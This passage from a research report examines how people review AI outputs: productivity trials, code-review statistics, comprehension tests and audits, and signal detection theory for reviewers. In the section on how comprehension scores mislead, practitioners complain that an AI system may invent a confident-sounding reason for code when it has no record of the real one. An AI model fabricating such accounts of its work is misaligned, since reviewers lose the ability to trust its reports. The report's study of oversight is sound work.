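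The 19% estimate is uncertain. Lijo's re-analysis of the same data puts the increase in time at 19% for a typical task and 24% for total hours, but a statistical method better suited to so few developers gives a range for the 19% figure that just includes zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, since a 20% saving lies far outside any of these ranges.

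The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues consider its results unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Nine developers from the first trial returned, and Lijo reports that they took about 18% less time with AI. The researchers think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. They also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, and any organisation that logs minutes per task will have the same problem.

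More recent work covers whole companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the estimate as about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate measures research progress and can't be converted into time saved per task.

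None of these results establishes whether the finished work was good. In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, who co-wrote both papers on the developer trials, says of the first paper that time savings measure only one aspect of productivity.

### How review time limits the speed-up

If a person has to check every output, checking limits how much time AI can save. For a task that takes *H* minutes by hand, *L* minutes for the AI to draft and *V* minutes to check:

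speed-up ≤ *H* ÷ (*L* + *V*)

Lijo applies this to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI work on professional tasks with work by human experts. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 produced in about 4.5 minutes. The speed-up is therefore at most 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6 times, assuming the expert never has to fix anything. If the expert redoes the 61% of drafts that weren't better than their own work, the speed-up falls to 1.1 times. OpenAI's announcement said leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

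A better model than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, should leave less to redo, but it would barely raise the maximum speedup. Even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly would make this process only 3.7 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. This calculation uses the time experts spent grading drafts as a stand-in for review time and assumes they miss no errors.

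Once drafting takes a few minutes, most of the time that can still be saved is spent on checking. An organisation that rewards speed then mainly rewards reviewers for checking less, unless it also makes outputs easier to check.

### Review activity in public code repositories

Software is a good place to study review activity because many projects publish their review records. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which colleagues can comment on or approve before someone merges it into the project. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were widely used for coding, with October 2025 to June 2026.

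Regular contributors submitted far more code in the later period, with a median increase of 183%. The share of merged changes that a human reviewed stayed about the same, at 77% to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026 for changes with no detectable AI involvement. The June 2026 share was lower, at 71%, for changes with visible AI involvement, but that gap disappears when projects with more contributors get more weight. By this measure, review seems to have kept up with the increase in code.

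In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detectable AI use and 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

The monthly data suggest a more specific explanation, which is that reviewers commented on each change nearly as much as before, but the changes got longer. For changes without detectable AI use, comments per reviewer on each reviewed change fell slightly, from about 1.4 in January 2024 to 1.2 in January 2026, while the average reviewed change grew from about 350 lines to 550.

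Comments are an activity measure too, so the decline doesn't prove that reviewers missed more errors. Better code needs fewer comments, and automatic tools may now raise points that reviewers used to raise. The line counts include files no human wrote. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some changes in the "no AI" group probably involved AI. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question developers about their work, partly because review statistics can't establish that anyone understood it.

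A second study found much lower rates of recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and a human visibly took part in reviewing the other 16%.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a review. Bodkin and colleagues counted a formal approval even if the reviewer wrote nothing, while Duma and colleagues counted a change as reviewed only if someone commented. In Bodkin and colleagues' dataset, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, 20% to 26% of merged changes had a human comment on any line of code. Most human reviews therefore left no comment on the code itself. Some of those reviewers will have read the code closely and found nothing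 to say, but neither dataset can identify them.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a human visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so AI authorship does not explain the low figure either. But 26% of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on code written by people. Counting every comment as scrutiny would therefore overestimate how much evaluation agents' code received.

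### How developers oversee agents

Interviews can reveal some of what these records omit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents, in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

The developers did much of their oversight before there was anything to review. They wrote standing instructions, listed files that an agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched agents at work. A log that starts when a finished draft appears would leave out this preparation, so it could make a careful developer look hasty.

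The developers often relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished code. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents are too fast and complex for anyone to follow in full. But passing tests can be misleading, as they were in a third of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set.

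One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he told the researchers. But he admitted that he couldn't judge Go code well, so even a long review time would be poor evidence that he would have noticed a mistake.

Another developer insisted on knowing what every line did, because colleagues relied on him to explain how the code worked. Reviewing like this is slow, and it gets slower when the agent makes mistakes. Some developers said they had to reread everything after each fix they requested, in case the agent had changed something else.

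### The cost of slow review

Slower review is not necessarily better. People are waiting for the result, and for most of them the output was already right. In the office, 95% of patients gain nothing from the time a reviewer spends on their reply. For someone appealing against a refusal of unemployment benefit, a month's delay may mean a month without rent money, even if the eventual decision is correct.

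If the office asked reviewers to spend 4 minutes on each draft instead of 3 but hired nobody, they would catch about 53 more of every 500 errors, according to the checking model. But reading and rework already fill their 582 hours a month, so they would finish only about 7,800 of the 10,000 drafts that arrive each month. The backlog would grow by about 2,200 drafts a month, and within three months a new draft would wait nearly four weeks for review.

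Under the model, each minute of checking also catches fewer errors than the one before. The first minute catches 132 errors in every 500, the second 97, the third 71 and the fourth 53. At some point, an extra hour of checking does less good than an hour spent clearing the queue or rechecking the few drafts that could do serious harm.

Completion time is therefore worth measuring, but alongside errors in the finished work. Lijo recommends reporting two figures for any use of AI, both from a comparison with people working unaided:

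time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

extra escaped errors = error rate of finished work with AI − error rate without AI

A blind audit of the finished work in both groups gives the error rates. If AI saves time without adding errors, the decision is easy. If it also adds errors, the decision depends on how serious the uncaught errors are. AI can also slow the work while improving it. In one trial in Lijo's survey of the evidence, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning, but a count of cases per hour would have shown only the slowdown.

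## Testing whether reviewers understand what they approve

An organisation needs a comprehension test to find out whether a reviewer understood a draft, because activity measures can't show this. The test is a task that is hard to do without understanding the draft, such as answering questions about it, explaining it unaided or searching it for altered lines.

Organisations have two reasons to test whether reviewers understand what they approve. First, a reviewer who doesn't understand a draft seems unlikely to notice its errors. Second, somebody may have to change, defend or repair the work later, which is harder if nobody understood it. There is little direct evidence for the first reason, though it sounds obvious and proposals to test reviewers often rely on it.

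### What a test can cover

A test can cover the output, its subject matter or the AI system's typical failures, and a reviewer may know one without the others. The developer who released a feature in Go, for example, had read the output but didn't know the language.

Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease asks the invented office whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI drafts a reply telling her to avoid ibuprofen, take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day instead, and book a kidney blood test within two weeks. The office could test whether reviewers understand the output by asking which fact in her record explains the advice. It could test their knowledge of the subject by asking how ibuprofen can harm someone with kidney disease. To test their knowledge of the AI system, it could tell them that the system can't see letters from other hospitals and ask which parts of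 the draft might therefore be wrong.

These tests need different schedules. Subject knowledge changes slowly, so the office might test it when a reviewer starts and once a year after that. Knowledge of the AI system can go out of date whenever the vendor changes the model. Understanding of the output varies from one draft to the next, so the office can measure it only by sampling drafts.

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify well how deep that understanding must go. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, Mahmoud (2026) recommends teaching through repeated practice on outputs that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the context, or correct for the wrong reason. The same mix would make a good test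 of whether reviewers know how their AI system fails.

### Test formats

Five formats cover most of what organisations and researchers do. Each has its own way of giving a reviewer too much credit.

| Format | Sample item for the ibuprofen draft | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | "Why does the draft advise against ibuprofen?", with four answers to choose from | Reviewers can guess, or recognise a phrase from the draft |
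| Unaided explanation | Close the draft, then explain its advice to a colleague and say what would change it | Fluent speakers can sound better informed than they are |
| Predicting behaviour | "If the record didn't mention kidney disease, what would the AI advise?" | A reviewer can predict the AI's answer without knowing whether it is right |
| Modifying the work | "The patient replies that she also has liver disease. Change the draft." | Reviewers may know the subject well enough to write a new reply without having followed the old one |
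| Finding altered lines | The office has changed "two weeks" to "two months". Find what is wrong. | Reviewers may simply remember the original wording |

A prediction is easy to mark, because the office can remove the kidney disease from a copy of the record and run the AI again. The equivalent in software is to ask the reviewer what a function will return for an unusual input and then run it. Explanations are harder to mark, so someone should write down the points a good answer would contain before the test, and two people should score each answer separately. If they often disagree, the scores depend too much on who is marking.

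Reviewers should take the test without AI, because their performance with it can be a poor guide to what they know. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask for AI help in the second of three phases. In the third phase, when AI was unavailable, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Even so, the scores of those who used AI overstated how well they would do alone.

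### Scoring and guessing

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to mark, but they reward guessing. A reviewer who knows half the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about a quarter of the guesses right. The average score is therefore 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. If *k* is the share of answers the reviewer knows and *n* is the number of options:

expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

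*k* = (*n* × score − 1)/(*n* − 1)

Someone who knows nothing averages 25% on such a test by guessing, so a score of 62.5% is halfway between knowing nothing and knowing everything. Guessing also shrinks the differences between groups. If trained reviewers know 20 percentage points more of the material than untrained ones, their average scores will differ by only 15 points.

The correction for guessing assumes that reviewers guess blindly. A reviewer who knows half the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the rest will average 75%, and the formula will estimate that they know 67% of the answers. The correction also works badly for short tests. With four questions and a pass mark of two, a reviewer who knows nothing will pass 26% of the time.

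When the office asks reviewers to find altered lines, it should also count the lines they mark wrongly, because someone who marks every line will find every alteration.

### Finding altered lines in AI-assisted code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used altered lines of code to test how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. Its analysis covered 35 people with at least basic knowledge of Java, including students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person was given three short programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They wrote the code for one task themselves, wrote the code for another with the help of a language model in a chat window, and only read the description of the third.

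In this crossover design, every participant works under every condition, so a difference between conditions can't come from one condition having more capable people. The researchers also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition.

The researchers didn't tell participants that a comprehension test was coming, because participants might then have studied the code more closely than usual. Participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' checks. The experimenter then made four small changes to each of a participant's two programs, such as turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. For the third task, participants got a ready-made program with five changes. They searched all three programs for the changes, with the task description but no other help.

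| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations found | 88.5% (124 of 140) | 80% (112 of 140) | 66.9% (117 of 175) |
| Wrong marks | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per alteration found | 37 s | 60 s | 109 s |

Participants missed 16 alterations in code they had written themselves and 28 in code they had written with AI, which is 75% more. After adjusting for the task, its order and the participants' experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people also needed 21.7% less time per alteration in self-written code. This difference in speed is less certain and could be very small, since the plausible range is about 1% to 38%.

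By the same adjusted measure, participants took 2.7 times as long per alteration in unseen code as in their own. The unseen-code condition is the closest to an ordinary review checkpoint, where reviewers first see an output when they have to approve it. Most of the debate about AI and understanding concerns people who prompt the AI themselves, but reviewers who had no part in producing the work may start with less understanding of it.

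Participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average to write a program with the AI and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They saved about ten minutes on writing and lost half a minute in the later search, which seems well worth it unless one of the 12 additional misses would have had serious consequences.

Participants were partly aware of the difference. They rated their understanding of the two programs they had produced on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 33 participants, 18 gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated the self-written one higher and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher. The ratings were somewhat informative, as a rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per alteration. But 27 of the 33 rated their understanding of the AI-assisted code 4 or 5, so a manager who only asked staff whether they understood their code would have found little reason to worry.

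In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, participants who relied more on the AI, keeping more of its code and pasting more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each alteration. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described being done once the tests passed.

The programs were small, with only one function to write in each, and participants were tested in the same session. The model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small, older model that the researchers ran locally with reasoning turned off. When they gave it only the description of one of the tasks, all ten of its first attempts failed. Participants had to fix its code, and may have learned how the code worked by doing so. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could leave people with less understanding because they would intervene less, or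 with more because the code would look more like what they expected. The experiment also didn't cover agents that edit files directly.

### Learning a subject with AI help

Other experiments have tested knowledge of the subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people who use AI still acquire the skills they need to supervise it. According to InfoQ (2026), they recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. The engineers had to learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them, and use it to complete two coding tasks. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

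Anthropic reports that in a trial run by its researchers, engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, not 17% as news coverage described it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been chance. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to a reviewer's work because they ask why code fails.

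Engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the engineers chose how to use it. Those keener to learn may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people who took supervised tests, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate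 performance but lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. These results don't support a general claim that AI makes people understand less, but they make it risky to assume that someone who produced good work with AI has learned the subject.

Two more experiments tested whether people understood code they had worked on. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had programmers change unfamiliar software with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The programmers got more done with Copilot, but their comprehension scores didn't rise to match, and those who gained more speed didn't gain more understanding. With only 15 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

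Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 students to build a website. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot and had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent helped students complete the website, but they answered fewer questions about their code correctly and were no better prepared to extend it without the agent. Students who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically understood less. They knew they understood less and still preferred the agent, because it was quick and easy.

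### Comprehension debt

When people approve work faster than they come to understand it, the amount of approved work they don't understand grows. Software developers call this comprehension debt or cognitive debt, because someone will have to gain the missing understanding later. They use the two terms inconsistently, sometimes for one person's lack of understanding and sometimes for a whole team's. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding they need for current or future work.

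Under this definition, nobody has to understand everything. A developer who can't explain a payment module creates no debt if a colleague can, and a team creates no debt by not understanding a prototype that it will throw away next week. In the invented office, a one-off reply to a patient creates little debt, but a standard letter that the office will reuse and amend for years could create much more.

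Comprehension debt is easy to overlook because the work itself can be good. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries from 207 students who built an app in teams over eight weeks. Some students described adding AI-generated code that worked, then having trouble when they needed to change it. One found it hard to understand even the simplest syntax of the language. Others avoided the problem by rewriting the AI's code before they used it.

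Professionals report similar trouble. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. The builders said code arrived faster than they could understand or review it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Some of the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed suggest accepting that people won't fully understand the code. If a team keeps good specifications and tests, it could have an AI rebuild a faulty program from scratch without anyone understanding the old one. Somebody would still have to understand the specifications and tests well enough to know whether they are right.

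Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles and other documents, mostly by practitioners, for ways to limit the debt. A common suggestion is a comprehension gate, which stops a change from going ahead until someone can explain it. One version has the coding agent quiz the developer and refuse to save the change to the project until the answers are good enough. Another proposal is a quarterly audit, in which a team lists the files that change most often, checks which came from AI and sees whether two engineers can explain each one. These are accounts of what practitioners do or recommend, and Tavantzis and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the methods work.

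### Does understanding predict errors caught?

Oertel and colleagues can't settle this question because their experiment measured comprehension by having people find errors. They chose this measure because people usually detect errors while working out what code does. That assumption is reasonable, but the experiment relies on it and so can't confirm it. This hardly matters to an organisation that only wants to know whether reviewers find errors, since the same task tests that directly.

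The other experiments have similar gaps. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the debugging questions were part of the comprehension score, so they can't be used to test what the score predicts. Balepur and colleagues tested understanding separately from a practical task, but the task was to extend a website, not to find what was wrong with one. Students in Ahmad's study said they couldn't detect the AI's mistakes in subjects they didn't know, but Ahmad didn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

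The best evidence of a link comes from the background questions Oertel and colleagues asked. Participants who rated their general programming skill one point higher took 37% less time per alteration, but each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. Subject knowledge therefore seems to help people find errors, although this rests on self-ratings from 35 people. Years of experience seem a poor substitute for testing what somebody knows.

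Knowledge also doesn't help if a reviewer abandons it, as some students in the German diagnosis trial did after consulting the model. Those students might still have passed a test of the subject, so a high score is decent evidence that a reviewer could catch an error but much weaker evidence that they will.

Checking may also improve understanding. Oertel and colleagues report that in the Copilot experiment, people who checked the code often also understood it better. Their understanding may have made them better at checking, but it may equally have come from checking. If it came from checking, an organisation would gain more from giving reviewers time to check than from sending them on a course.

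The invented office could test the link for itself. Its 582 hours of work a month would keep about four full-time reviewers busy, and comparing four people's test scores with their catch rates would show almost nothing. Comparing drafts would be more useful. Suppose the reviewers judge 100 drafts that contain known defects, and after each decision they answer a question about the draft:

| | Drafts | Defects caught | Catch rate |
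|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer answered correctly** | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| **Reviewer answered wrongly** | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| **Total** | 100 | 60 | 60% |

In this invented result, reviewers catch more defects in the drafts they understand. The comprehension question has to come after the decision, because asking it earlier would prompt a second look. It must also concern a sound part of the draft, or it would measure whether the reviewer had noticed the defect. Some drafts are easier both to understand and to check, so several reviewers should judge each draft, and the office should compare those who understood it with those who didn't. Even then, careful reviewers may be better at both understanding drafts and catching defects. To learn whether training would raise the catch rate, the office would have to train some reviewers chosen at random and compare them with the rest.

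### How comprehension scores mislead

Reviewers who remember the original code can spot an alteration without understanding the code. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants said they remembered the original for an average of 59% of the alterations they found in self-written code and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code, or roughly 74 and 38 alterations. They found only 12 more alterations in self-written code overall, so memory could explain the entire difference.

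Memory of this kind doesn't help at a real checkpoint. In the experiment, participants could notice that a line had changed because the experimenter had altered working programs. When an AI system writes a defective draft, the reviewer has no earlier, correct version to remember. Asking a reviewer to adapt the draft for a new situation gives memory less of an advantage, though the answers take longer to mark.

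Reviewers can also learn to pass the test without understanding what they approve. If the office always alters a number, reviewers will soon learn to check the numbers and skim everything else. Their scores would rise, but they might catch fewer other defects. A comprehension gate is especially easy to pass this way, because a developer can ask a second AI for the explanation and repeat it to the first. Changing the format between tests and giving little notice both help.

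Understanding also fades, and most of the coding experiments tested people soon after they finished the work, when their scores were probably highest. Mahmoud suggests asking people to make a change some time later, when they no longer have the original conversation with the AI. How much a low score matters depends on the test's purpose. A clinician who has forgotten last month's letter may have understood it well when she approved it. But if an engineer has forgotten how last month's payment code works, the team has a problem however well he once knew it.

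Finally, an explanation can raise a reviewer's confidence more than their accuracy, a risk that researchers have also examined in medical experiments. Mahmoud warns that fluent output can be most persuasive to the people who know least about the subject. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complain that an AI system may make up a confident-sounding reason for code when it has no record of the real one. A reviewer who reads that reason can repeat it, and will pass any test that only requires giving a reason.

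The office can detect this by asking reviewers how sure they are of each answer:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers correct

Suppose reviewers' average confidence and average score are both 60%. After they read the AI's explanations, their confidence rises to 80% but their score rises only to 65%. They have learned a little, but they are now overconfident by 15 percentage points and may check the next draft less carefully. If the office had recorded only the scores, it would have concluded that the explanations were a modest success.

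### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a detailed procedure, the comprehension audit, for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research or software to find out whether they understand it. Nobody has tried the procedure yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

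The auditors would choose some work at random and some because it is important or shows signs that nobody reviewed it properly. They would question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of it an AI did. The meeting would be like a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display files but not to answer the auditors' questions.

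The required depth of understanding depends on the topic:

| Tier | What it covers | What staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions | Thorough answers, including edge cases and ways the work could fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | A good grasp, and signs that they took proper care |
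| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

The team passes or fails together. For every important aspect, at least one member must be able to answer questions. The team can receive a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap concerns something less critical or was left by a colleague's departure. A single critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about something central, is enough for the team to fail.

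After a failure, the company would have to pause all releases, even for internal use, of every system that depends on the work until the auditors confirmed that the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

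Auditors have to judge what people understood when they approved the work. Staff would therefore get only short notice, and would have to say when an answer drew on something they learned after approving the work. Auditors would also look for documents from the time of approval that support the answers.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, and the auditors pick *n* pieces at random, then:

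chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, 45 audits have only a 90% chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting widespread failures of understanding but may easily miss a few badly understood projects.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, with no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. That might be reasonable for a change to how a company trains its most powerful model, but it is far too much for a letter that takes 3 minutes to check. The pilot would test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. But if the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody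 could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at finding gaps. The auditors could check this by also questioning staff about work those staff had no part in, and seeing whether the audit exposed their ignorance.

### Individual scores and team scores

One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues argues that nobody should track or report individual comprehension scores. Tavantzis and colleagues agree that organisations should measure comprehension only for teams and use the result to decide where people need to share knowledge. Developers already work under pressure to produce more. If a low score could damage their careers, they would have good reason to hide what they don't understand, and the test would miss the gaps it was meant to find.

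Bodkin and colleagues take a similar view, despite the severe consequences they propose for companies. Under their scheme, a failed audit can't count against anyone in a performance review, and no single person has to answer for everything. They want to avoid scapegoating an engineer when the cause was management pressure to hand more work to AI.

People may check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision, which is one argument for individual accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable did more to verify automated advice and showed less automation bias. Some industries already test individuals because one person's ignorance can be disastrous, and nuclear operators, for instance, need a licence.

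A team score also suits software development better than it suits the office's checkpoint. A developer who doesn't understand a module can ask a colleague who does, but only one reviewer reads each draft at the checkpoint. If three of the four reviewers scored 90% and the fourth scored 30%, the team's average would still be 75%. But with an equal share of the work, the fourth would handle about 125 defective drafts a month, and the other reviewers' knowledge wouldn't help those patients.

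The argument for looking at individual results is stronger for a checkpoint like this. The office could use the results to decide what training each reviewer needs and which drafts that reviewer may approve alone, but not to decide pay or promotion. Doing this fairly would take more than one short test. On ten four-option questions with a pass mark of seven, a reviewer who knows 70% of the material and guesses the rest would fail about one time in six.

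## How often reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer can understand a draft and still approve the mistake in it. To find out how often this happens, an organisation has to count the defective outputs that reviewers detect and the ones they miss. Besides the false alarm rate, which is 2% of sound drafts, someone who knew which of the invented office's 10,000 drafts were defective could calculate two more rates:

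catch rate = defective drafts flagged ÷ all defective drafts = 300 ÷ 500 = 60%

share of flags that are right = defective drafts flagged ÷ all drafts flagged = 300 ÷ 490 = 61%

The catch rate and the share of correct flags are so close only by coincidence. The catch rate measures how well the review protects patients, and the share of correct flags measures how much of the rework is worth doing.

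The share of flags that are right also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a new model cut the AI error rate to 1% and reviewers worked as before, they would flag 60 of the 100 defective drafts and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 23% of their flags would be right. A manager who saw that most flags were wrong might mistakenly think the reviewers had become careless.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The reviewers judge 9,610 of the 10,000 drafts correctly, or 96.1%, but someone who approved every draft unread would score 95%.

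### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to flag

A catch rate can rise because reviewers get better at telling defective drafts from sound ones, or because they flag more drafts of both kinds. Simple accuracy scores often mix up these two causes, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but signal detection theory separates them.

The theory assumes that reviewers work with uncertain evidence. Each draft seems more or less suspicious to the person reading it. Defective drafts seem more suspicious on average, but some read perfectly well, and some sound drafts contain an odd phrase or an unusual dose. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of draft, and the two curves have the same width. Two numbers then describe a reviewer:

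- **Sensitivity** is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell defective drafts from sound ones at all. (Doctors use the same word for what is here called the catch rate.)
- **Criterion** is how suspicious a draft must seem before the reviewer flags it, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive number means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

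Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. For the office, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, so:

sensitivity = 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3

criterion = −½ × (0.25 − 2.05) = 0.9

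The average defective draft therefore seems 2.3 standard deviations more suspicious to reviewers than the average sound one. They flag a draft only when it seems suspicious well beyond the midpoint between those two averages, which makes sense when 95% of drafts are sound.

Now suppose the manager changes how readily reviewers flag drafts but not how well they recognise errors. Their sensitivity stays at 2.3, and the theory gives these results:

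| Criterion | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Share of flags that are right | Wrong drafts sent out a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5% | 39% | 81% | 327 |
| **0.9 (now)** | **2%** | **60%** | **61%** | **295** |
| 0.5 | 5% | 75% | 44% | 364 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85% | 31% | 551 |

The last column assumes that reviewers still repair every error they flag and spoil half of the sound drafts they flag. At a criterion of 0.1, the office would send out 551 wrong drafts a month, more than the 500 it would send with no review, even though reviewers would catch 85% of errors. If they caught 85% of errors but flagged only 2% of sound drafts, which would require a sensitivity of 3.1, the office would send out only 170 wrong drafts.

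You can't tell from one pair of rates whether the bell curves are realistic. If reviewers know nothing about a certain drug interaction, drafts that overlook it will never seem suspicious, and a lower threshold won't help much. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every error in a small sample or raises no false alarms, because *z* is then infinite. Analysts often add 0.5 to each of the four counts to avoid this.

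Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and consider how the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and the criterion. Distinguishing the two helps in choosing a remedy. Gaube and colleagues note that people can miss relevant cues because of a badly designed screen, too little time, or gaps in their attention, motivation or training. Putting the patient's record next to the draft might therefore raise sensitivity, whereas a reminder that AI makes mistakes might only make reviewers flag more.

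### Errors that never reach a reviewer

The office's reviewers see every draft. An organisation that can't afford this might have software pass most outputs automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Coverage is the share of defective outputs that reach a reviewer, and it limits what the checkpoint can achieve:

share of all defective outputs caught = coverage × catch rate

If the software sent reviewers only 350 (70%) of the 500 defective drafts and they caught 60% of those, the checkpoint would catch 210, or 42% of the total. Reviewers would never have seen 150 of the 290 that escaped. Testing the reviewers wouldn't reveal this problem, because they would still catch 60% of the defective drafts they saw.

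Coverage can depend heavily on technical details. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight versions agreed with human coders' existing labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. Yorke then worked out which answers a person would see if every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 were referred for review.

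The rule referred 0.9% of answers under one version and 41% under another. If the human labels are right, nearly 30% of the answers were wrong even in the most accurate version. So where the rule referred 0.9% of answers, even perfect reviewers could have caught at most about 3% of the errors.

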